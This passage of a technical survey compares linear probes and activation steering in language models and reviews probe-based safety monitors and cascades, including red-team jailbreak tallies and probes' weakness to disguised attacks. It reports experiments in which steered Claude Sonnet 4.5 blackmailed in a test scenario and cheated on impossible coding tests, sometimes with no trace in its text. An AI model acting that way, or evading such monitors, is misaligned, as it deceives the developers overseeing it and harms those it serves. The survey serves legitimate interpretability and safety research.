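At $\lambda=0$ this is the Fisher discriminant, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average variance of a coordinate within a class.

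A stronger push usually changes behaviour more, but it also disturbs the model more. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until it had the same side effect on a set $N$ of 200 unrelated sentences:

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far steering moves the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if nothing changes.

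The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was near $\lambda=\tau$ and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. When the comparison was repeated at ten layers, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases. These cases share models and data, so they are far from 60 independent confirmations.

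The earlier example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose that later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the noisy one. A push of length 1 along the mean difference moves that coordinate by 0.89, and one along the discriminant moves it by 0.12. With $\tau=2.125$, the family gives:

| $\lambda$ | AUROC as a probe | Movement of the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 0.94 | 0.12 |
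| $\tau$ | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| $10\tau$ | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The discriminant detects the state best because it relies on the quiet second coordinate, but pushing that coordinate does nothing. If later layers responded only to the second coordinate, the discriminant would move it by 0.99 and the mean difference by 0.45, so the ranking would reverse. The activations of the two classes can't show which case holds, because the answer depends on the layers that come afterwards. (The best probe here is at $\lambda=0$ only because the covariance is known exactly, which it never is for real activations.)

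Sadeghi and Becker could predict much of the steering curve by assuming that only a push's component along the mean difference changes behaviour. At the probing end of the family, the directions were 63 to 76 degrees away from the mean difference. The limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, not enough to make up for the angle. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

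The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction beat it by 27% to 56%. That advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers fitted the probe on the same texts they steered. The best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering in all six combinations. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula instead of training probes. For truthfulness, they measured the gap in probability between true and false answers, which can change without changing the model's answer.

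They also transferred directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over guessing. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, and in 11 of 12 pairs they kept a smaller share than the probe did. Some of the loss probably comes from the map, which fitted the concept texts poorly. Still, Tsatsos's finding that old probes often work on a model's successors is not a good reason to expect old steering directions to work on them too.

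The mean difference is a sensible default for steering, but other directions sometimes work better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The mean difference separated the cases best, but steering along it raised compliance only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530.

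### What the later layers respond to

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break down the effect of a small push into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability $q$ of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. If $v$ is the push and $J$ is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the output scores, then

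$$\Delta q \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\cdot\sqrt{q(1-q)}\cdot \mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv).$$

Here $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output scores at all. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, most of this sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the available dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than trained probes and 90% more than random directions, which helps explain why mean differences often steer better.

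Responsiveness depends on the context through √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.4 when p is 20% and 0.01 when p is 0.01%, so the same push has one-fortieth of the effect at the lower probability. When Shafran and Geva steered gently enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mostly from the context.

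Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the scores that rise belong to the right tokens. It varied between contexts, and when it was negative, steering towards a concept made the concept less likely. A direction that works on one set of prompts can therefore have the opposite effect on another, so an average steering effect may hide prompts on which the intervention does harm.

Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. The median steering effect rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. This is good evidence that measurement can improve an intervention if it includes how the rest of the network responds. Their method needs a list of tokens that express the concept, which is easier to write for refusal than for "this prompt looks like a test".

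### Choosing a layer

A state can be easy to read at layers where steering does nothing. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Every probe was more than 93% accurate, including those at the early layers, where steering had no effect.

The logit lens was a better guide to how well steering would work. Billa recorded how often the lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer, then compared each concept's highest score with its largest steering effect. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The concept of a prompt's continent scored 0.70 on the lens, and steering raised the target answer's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. Concepts related to odd and even numbers mostly scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the target answer's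 probability by less than 0.01.

The lens predicts whether steering will work because it uses the same final comparison that turns a steered activation into an answer. A trained probe can pick out any difference in the activations, including differences that this comparison ignores. In one demonstration, Billa steered completions about London towards Paris. Steering failed at the middle layer, a common default, where the lens score was zero, but worked at a layer with a positive score.

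The correlation is high partly because of a floor effect. Concepts that the lens could not read at all had almost no steering effect, and a cluster of these raises the correlation without helping anyone choose between the remaining concepts. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 to 0.52 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. The correlation also depends on the concepts having similar formats. When Billa compared tasks with different numbers of answers and kinds of prompt, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A developer choosing between refusal and deception, for example, would be making a comparison closer to this one.

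Choosing the layer by lens score also worked well for four of five tasks. But for geography, it led to layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22. Using a tuned lens gave the right layer for geography but worked less well on the other four tasks. Gender was another failure, with a lens score of 0.50 but a steering effect of only 0.012. Billa suggests that steering had little room to raise the probability of "she", which was already about 0.4. This explanation seems incomplete, because the probability could still have risen by about 0.6.

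All the main tests used single-token answers. Many safety-relevant states affect a whole reply or a series of actions, and nobody has shown that the lens predicts control over those states. Researchers may also have to choose the layer again for each model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that a language direction could reliably change the language a model wrote in, but the best layers varied with the model, its size and the pair of languages. Removing the direction did not completely erase the model's choice of language, so the model probably represents that choice in other ways too.

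### Ablation, patching and steering compared

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or one direction within it, to test whether the behaviour depends on what was removed. Patching tests whether an activation from another run is enough to change the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) applied both methods, along with steering, to the same kind of mistake in five open models.

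Agarwal and colleagues collected errors in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. The errors came from two tasks, 4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote a minus where a determinant needed a plus and answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers used the logit lens to find the layer at which the written sign had its largest lead over the other sign. This layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the errors they could locate, depending on the model and task.

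They then subtracted a direction for "minus" at the layers that contributed most to the sign. The table shows the results at the highest strength and combines the cases used to develop the method with the held-out cases.

| Model | Determinant errors located in the last quarter | Wrong minus signs flipped, determinants | Wrong minus signs flipped, integration | Correct minus signs broken, determinants |
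|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 54% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 76% | 63% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 37% | 42% |

On the held-out cases alone, the share of errors flipped ranged from 4% to 93%, although the 93% is 13 of only 14 errors. Random directions of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases, so the effects came from the chosen direction, not from general disturbance. Agarwal and colleagues wrote down their predictions before scoring the held-out data, and 23 of 29 were correct.

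Phi-4 barely responded, although its errors were at least as well localized as those of any other model. Many layers helped produce the sign, and ablating the fifteen that contributed most reduced the wrong sign's logit lead by only 1.34. The median lead was 17.8, which makes the wrong sign about 50 million times as probable as the right one. When the researchers tuned the intervention's strength separately for each case, they still flipped only about half.

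Redundancy between layers can also make ablation misleading, so a null result from one layer is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a state. Removing the sign direction from any single layer did almost nothing in most models, but removing it from five layers together sharply reduced the wrong sign's lead in Llama and, for determinants, in Qwen.

When the researchers patched activations from correct runs into runs with errors, they repaired almost nothing. Patching in the other direction could break correct answers, and did so in 79 of 107 cases for Mistral. The activations seem to encode which sign to write, but not whether it is correct. This fits the last column of the table, where subtracting the direction in Llama broke 95% of the correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs. A developer who counted only the repaired errors would think the intervention had fixed the model's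 arithmetic, when it had mostly removed minus signs.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that layers that always push towards minus are easier to steer than layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their results fit this poorly, because they classify Llama's key layer as an amplifier and Llama was one of the easiest models to steer. Redundancy and the size of the lead explain Phi-4 better. The study can't show whether sharper localization helps a little, because localization was high everywhere. It does show that good localization isn't enough, at least for this kind of error.

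### States that resist correction

The sign errors had an obvious correction, since a wrong minus can only become a plus, but other states do not. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three million weights to solve arithmetic puzzles by searching and backtracking. Probes could predict whether it would reach a correct answer, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of its reasoning.

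The researchers then steered the model towards "correct" using probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimized specifically to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, token and strength, but no setting gave a consistent improvement. Among the main tests on attention components, the best result was five puzzles fixed out of 256, with three or four others broken. Steering did change how long the model searched and how often it backtracked, so it was strong enough to affect the model's behavior.

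A possible reason is that a signal for "this is going badly" doesn't indicate what to do next. The right move differs from puzzle to puzzle, but a fixed vector applies the same change every time. The model is tiny and was trained for a single task, so larger models may behave differently. Still, the same difficulty could arise for any state that describes success without specifying how to achieve it.

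*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. A probe's confidence in detecting an error was unrelated to how much steering helped on that question (correlation −0.002). About 88% of the signal that separated errors from other answers overlapped with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers had more success using the signal to decide when the model should decline to answer, which requires only reading the state.

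### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The clearest positive case comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model made by Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the model's activations that correspond to 171 emotions. For each emotion, they had the model write stories about characters experiencing it, averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most. The study doesn't address whether the model feels anything.

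Researchers tested whether an emotion's measured activation predicted the effect of steering the model with that emotion. They asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess ratings. For each emotion, they calculated the correlation between its activation on the activities' descriptions and the activities' scores. They then steered with 35 of the emotions and measured how the scores changed. Steering towards "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. Emotions whose activation correlated more positively with the scores also tended to raise the scores more when used for steering (r = 0.85 across the 35 emotions).

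Billa's probes detected a concept well at layers where it had no influence, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that steering will work. Sofroniew and colleagues checked whether the reading varied with the behaviour they wanted to change. Such a correlation gives a developer a better reason to try steering with a direction than a probe's accuracy does, though it won't always carry over.

Steering also changed behaviour that matters for safety. In a blackmail test, researchers steered the model at a strength of only 5% of the average length of an activation. It made the threat in 72% of runs when steered towards "desperate" and in none when steered towards "calm". On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one transcript, the steered model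 cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so someone reading its output would not have seen the cause.

Steering sometimes had unexpected effects. Blackmail peaked with weak steering towards "angry" and declined with stronger steering, because the model then revealed the secret to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from it made the model harsher. A developer who tested only for blackmail would probably have concluded that steering towards "calm" had no side effects.

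The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" are hard to explain as a general disturbance of the model. Still, the results of Fomin and colleagues on Gemma are a good reason to compare emotion steering with steering along unrelated directions for every new behaviour.

### Trial pushes

If the effect of strong steering is hard to predict from activations, a developer can try weak steering first. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested how much this helps on 3,000 questions from nine datasets. For each question, they fitted several directions meant to raise or lower the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They steered Qwen3 1.7B both ways along each direction at a strength of 0.1, then tried to predict the effects at 0.25 and 0.5.

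The researchers recorded changes in the target answer, in answers to related questions and in general knowledge. A change counted only if it was larger than 95% of the changes produced by random directions. An effect was "clean" if it changed the target answer without damaging the related answers or general knowledge. Most directions had no clean effect. The best method at one layer produced a clean effect for 12.3% of questions, compared with 8.9% for random directions, which had several chances to cross the threshold because the researchers tried several strengths.

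The next table shows how well different kinds of information predicted the results of the stronger pushes on the 500 questions that the researchers also used to compare models. Static measures include how well a direction separates the classes and how closely different directions agree.

| Effect to predict | AUROC with static measures | AUROC after adding the trial push |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer changes | 0.678 | 0.798 |
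| Related knowledge suffers | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| General knowledge suffers | 0.535 | 0.822 |
| Clean effect | 0.670 | 0.783 |

The static measures barely predicted damage, and the trial push improved every prediction. Two other small models showed the same pattern. A weak push unsurprisingly predicts the effects of a stronger one along the same direction, but the size of the difference matters because many researchers still choose interventions from static measures alone.

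Jing and colleagues also built a system that used the trial push to choose a strength or to leave the model unchanged. Compared with a single fixed strength, the system reduced damage to related answers from 6.0% to 1.8% when lowering the target's probability, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when raising it. It left the model unchanged in 39% to 45% of cases. It tested an average of about 2.6 strengths per case, compared with 26 for a full search. But its benefit over doing nothing was small, and statistically clear only for lowering the probability. When the model wrote answers freely, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

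### From a reading to an intervention

A reasonable procedure follows from these studies:

1. Measure the state with both a probe and a mean difference at several layers. Keep the probe for monitoring, and treat every direction as a candidate for steering.
2. Check whether the model uses the state. Ablate the direction at single layers and at several layers together, and patch activations between matched runs in both directions.
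3. Make a small trial push each way on new prompts. Measure the behaviour itself where possible, since token probabilities can move without changing what the model does.
4. Make pushes of the same size along random directions and along directions for unrelated concepts. If these work about as well, the chosen direction has no special claim to control the behaviour.
5. Record side effects on neutral text, on cases the model already handled correctly and on related behaviours such as sycophancy. Compare directions at equal side effects, not equal strengths.
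6. Raise the strength gradually, looking at results for individual prompts as well as the average, and repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

For steering, the trial push is reversible and takes little compute, so there is a strong case for making it first. Such a push is a less reliable guide to permanent changes. In a small test, Jing and colleagues found that features of their steering results transferred only weakly to ROME edits. A developer who plans to change a model's weights should therefore make trial edits on a copy and run the same comparisons and side-effect checks on it.

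## Acting on readings while the model runs

Developers can act on a reading without changing any weights. They can flag or block an exchange, or steer the model's activations while it writes. The main difficulty for a monitor is that harmful exchanges are rare.

### Why one probe is rarely enough

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, and fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 flags is right. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the probe catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

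$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When harm is this rare, $f$ affects precision much more than $t$ does. Catching every harmful exchange would add ten correct flags, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones.

Blocking everything the probe flags would mean refusing about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 90 harmful ones. An operator can instead send the flagged exchanges to a slower and more accurate classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. If this second stage keeps 95% of the correct flags and 0.5% of the false ones, about 86 correct and 50 false flags remain, few enough for people to read. The second stage runs on only 1% of traffic, so it adds little computation overall even if each check takes a lot.

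The second stage can't recover anything the first one misses. In this example, 10 of the 14 or 15 harmful exchanges that get through never reach the second, better classifier, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low and accept more false alarms. A cascade also works best when its two stages make different mistakes. The second classifier's 0.5% false positive rate has to hold for the harmless exchanges that the probe flagged because they look harmful. If it wrongly kept 5% of them, 500 false flags would remain and most flags would again be wrong.

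### Three monitoring systems

McKenzie and colleagues' probe for detecting high-stakes conversations caught 43% of them at a 1% false positive rate, which is too few for a monitor used alone. The probe reads layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe needs only about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor. In their cascade, the probe scores every conversation, a language model reads the ones whose scores are closest to the median, and the system averages the two scores. Having a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B read 40% of the conversations worked as well as having it read all of them. Even second-stage models that were worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B used alone.

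Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the classes. On a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is plainly harmless, so escalating exchanges with scores near the median would send the wrong cases to the second stage. An operator there should escalate those with the highest scores instead.

Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests read a single layer halfway through Gemini and cover only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues found that very long prompts were a problem for both the linear probe with mean pooling and an ordinary attention probe, which missed 88% of the attacks in them. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The windowed probe they selected uses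 a different pooling rule and missed 3% after training on short prompts alone.

They also built a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. At another setting, the cascade did better than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

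These results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini products, but the error rates come from test sets, not deployment. On those tests, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

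Anthropic's system also covers the model's replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that protects Claude against jailbreaks seeking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper's experiments, the probe worked best when it read every layer. The probe scores the exchange continuously as the model writes. This makes training harder because each label applies to a whole exchange, and harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly. Training the probe to score every token of a harmful exchange as harmful would teach it to flag harmless openings.

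To avoid this, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give the high-scoring positions more weight in training. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $y$ is the label and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, the probe minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\bar z_{k})}.$$

For two positions with scores of −2 and 3, the weights are about 0.7% and 99.3%. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, one confident mistake gets nearly all the weight. This weighting suits a monitor that can stop a reply after a single flag.

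When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. It includes the probe's score because the probe and the classifier were less correlated than two separate classifiers were. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe alone was almost as good as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

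In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, scoring real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. If only 100 were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would be wrong, but very few users would be affected.

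Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, which also refused 0.38% more harmless queries. The team's previous cascade had no probe and flagged 0.036% of traffic. Adding the probe cut the cost about eightfold but did not reduce refusals.

Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that extracts detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. This is the lowest rate among the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but it is based on a single vulnerability. Testers had found five in 569,000 attempts on the previous cascade. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the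 time. The test is therefore good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the computation the defence needs without badly weakening it, but weak evidence that it made the defence stronger. A clean record in a bounty programme also doesn't prove that a system is safe, since experts outside the programme broke the previous cascade on all eight questions, which nobody in the programme had managed.

| | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
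|---|---|---|---|
| State | High-stakes conversation | Request for help with a cyberattack | Harmful exchange about weapons |
| Layers read | One (31 of 80) | One (halfway) | All |
| Text covered | Conversation | User's input | Input and reply |
| Cost | Probe: about a millionth of a language-model monitor | Probe: under a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor | Whole system: about 1% extra compute |
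| Remaining failures | Misses 57% at a 1% false positive rate; humour and single words can mislead it | Misses 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of disguised ones | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts; the probe alone over-flags harmless science |

The failure rates aren't comparable across columns, because the states, models and tests all differ. How well probes work when people try to evade them is also unclear. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues warn that linear probes are vulnerable to targeted attacks, although these often require access to the model's internals. The Gemini results fit the warning better, since disguised attacks got past the probe twice as often as they got past Flash.

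These systems needed only a decodable state and known error rates on the traffic they would handle. Nobody had to trace an internal pathway, so their success is not evidence that the directions they use would be good targets for steering or redesign.

### Choosing a steering strength

Steering a model too weakly has no effect, but steering it too strongly damages the text, and with it the behaviour that the developer wanted. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured the effect of steering strength on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They added mean differences at layer 15 at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies. As strength increased, expression of the behaviour typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

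The gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how well a steering vector would work (correlation −0.045), so a developer has to try several strengths to find the one that works best. In a test on a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples still worked at higher strengths, probably because averaging over more examples removes noise.

Researchers have used several rules to pick a strength:

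- Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, find the widest range of strengths at which the text does not degenerate, then measure behaviour at five points within it. This shows how the effect grows but doesn't pick a single value.
- Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, score each reply from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and choose the strength with the best average harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give $3/(1/2+1/1+1/2) = 1.5$. A zero on any of the three makes the total zero, so a fluent reply full of the target concept earns nothing if it ignores the question.
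- *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tries up to five strengths on each relevant prompt and uses the smallest that changes the response enough.

The last rule seems best when a developer wants to prevent a specific behaviour, because extra strength only adds side effects, though it requires several attempts per prompt. The harmonic mean is more practical for a single setting, but it doesn't measure damage to mathematics, factual knowledge or safety, so developers have to test those separately.

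### Which behaviours respond

Most behaviours respond to steering to some extent. Ong and colleagues built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and refusal, and tested whether each vector changed its own behaviour in the expected direction. 52 vectors did so in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and 47 did in Qwen2.5 7B. They used only one layer per model, so some of the other behaviours might respond at a different layer.

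Bas and Novak compared steering a model with prompting it to play a role. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting the same model, and 71.3 against 69.4 on undesirable behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. But it scored 51.4 against 89.1 on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie. They conclude that steering works for dispositions but can't supply knowledge. The prompted model already had the knowledge, so the more precise problem is that adding one vector didn't make the model use it.

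Their ranking of the other categories is less reliable. In the experiment that varied steering strength, formatting habits and personas such as pirates reached higher peak scores than personality traits and undesirable behaviours. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits came first, and personas fell below undesirable behaviours. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both. Deception being a disposition is therefore not enough reason to assume that steering will work on it.

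### What steering costs

Steering reduced average coherence to 49.3 and average relevance to 44.0 in Bas and Novak's study, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths well past the peak and overstate the damage at a sensible strength.

Yang and colleagues give a fairer comparison because they look at how benefits and side effects change together. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and measured side effects on areas including knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation-steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than the main prompting method did without a higher average side effect. The next table gives some of their results for the 2B model. Each value is a change on a scale from 0 to 2, and the other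 languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at all layers) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
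| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The mean-difference vector had about the same effect on the concept in English and in other languages (a gain of 0.31 in both), but it did more than twice as much damage in the other languages. A developer who tested only whether the vector still worked on unfamiliar prompts would have missed the extra damage. Trained steering methods generally offered a better trade-off between effect and damage than the mean difference.

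The concepts in this study were mostly ordinary topics, and both models are small. The study also wasn't designed to capture the risk that a hostile user can write prompts to counter the developer's. Steering makes the most sense when instructions are too weak or the user is working against them.

Steering also often changes behaviours other than the one targeted. When Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour, roughly 22 to 33 others changed by a statistically significant amount. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas steering along random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Much of the change came from a single pattern, in which replies became either longer and more elaborate or terser.

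Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The usual shortcut of comparing the angle between two vectors cannot predict this difference, because the angle is the same whichever behaviour one steers. Angles explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction did not predict changes in refusal. A small overlap with a safety-related direction therefore does not guarantee that steering will leave safety unchanged.

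Ong and colleagues did better with a forecast that follows the vector through the network. They learned from unsteered text how a change at one layer carries over to a later one, then applied probes for the other behaviours to the predicted result. When the method flagged a major side effect, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. That accuracy is useful for deciding what to test, but too low to replace the test. The result also gives some support to measuring before intervening, because the forecast needs only readings from the unsteered model.

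### When a probe should decide whether to steer

Steering every reply makes sense if the developer wants to change every reply, for example to make the model more concise. If only a few exchanges need the change, constant steering also causes side effects in all the others. In the earlier example, steering all traffic would affect 999,900 harmless exchanges to correct 100 harmful ones. Using a probe with the same error rates to decide when to steer would limit steering to 90 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones, but would leave 10 harmful ones unsteered.

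Such a gate needs two findings, a decodable condition and a controllable behaviour, and it can use a different vector for each. This is convenient because the direction that detects a state best may steer poorly. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used one vector to recognize harmful prompts and another to cause refusal:

$$\tilde h = h + g(h)\,\alpha v,$$

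where $g(h)$ is 1 if the prompt matches the condition and 0 otherwise. In a small Qwen 1.5 model, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%. Without the gate, the same model even refused to name two countries that use the euro. But 2.2% would still mean about 22,000 refusals per million harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were also ordinary instructions, not ones that sounded dangerous, so the rate could be much higher on harder cases.

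A gate can also vary the strength of steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe at each steered layer to output a number between 0 and 1 for every token, and the token gets that fraction of the full change. This improved the trade-off between reducing toxic text and preserving other abilities, including in comparison with Lee and colleagues' method. Developers train the probes on unsteered activations, but in use the probes read activations that steering at earlier layers has already altered, so developers need to test the gate and the steering together. *GAPS* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for changing all dimensions at once, and gates them individually.

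*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a single direction both to read and to steer. The direction separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. Activation capping leaves an activation alone unless its projection on this direction falls below a threshold $\tau$, and then raises it to the threshold:

$$\tilde h = h - v\,\min(h^\top v-\tau,\,0).$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau = 2$, an activation with a projection of 3 stays the same, while one with a projection of −1 moves by 3 along $v$, just enough to reach $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large set of responses, which is close to the default assistant's average projection. Capping was useful only when it covered several layers at once, and the best settings used 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

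Capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. Before steering, the jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The reading is also only a rough guide to harm, because a model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

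## Using a measured state as a training target

Steering changes a model's behavior only while it is turned on. To make a lasting change, a developer can retrain the model until its activations score differently, for example until a harmfulness probe stops firing on its answers. Measurement has to come first because the probe's score determines how training changes the weights. But training can also make the probe less reliable, since a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law).

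### How a score can fall while behaviour stays the same

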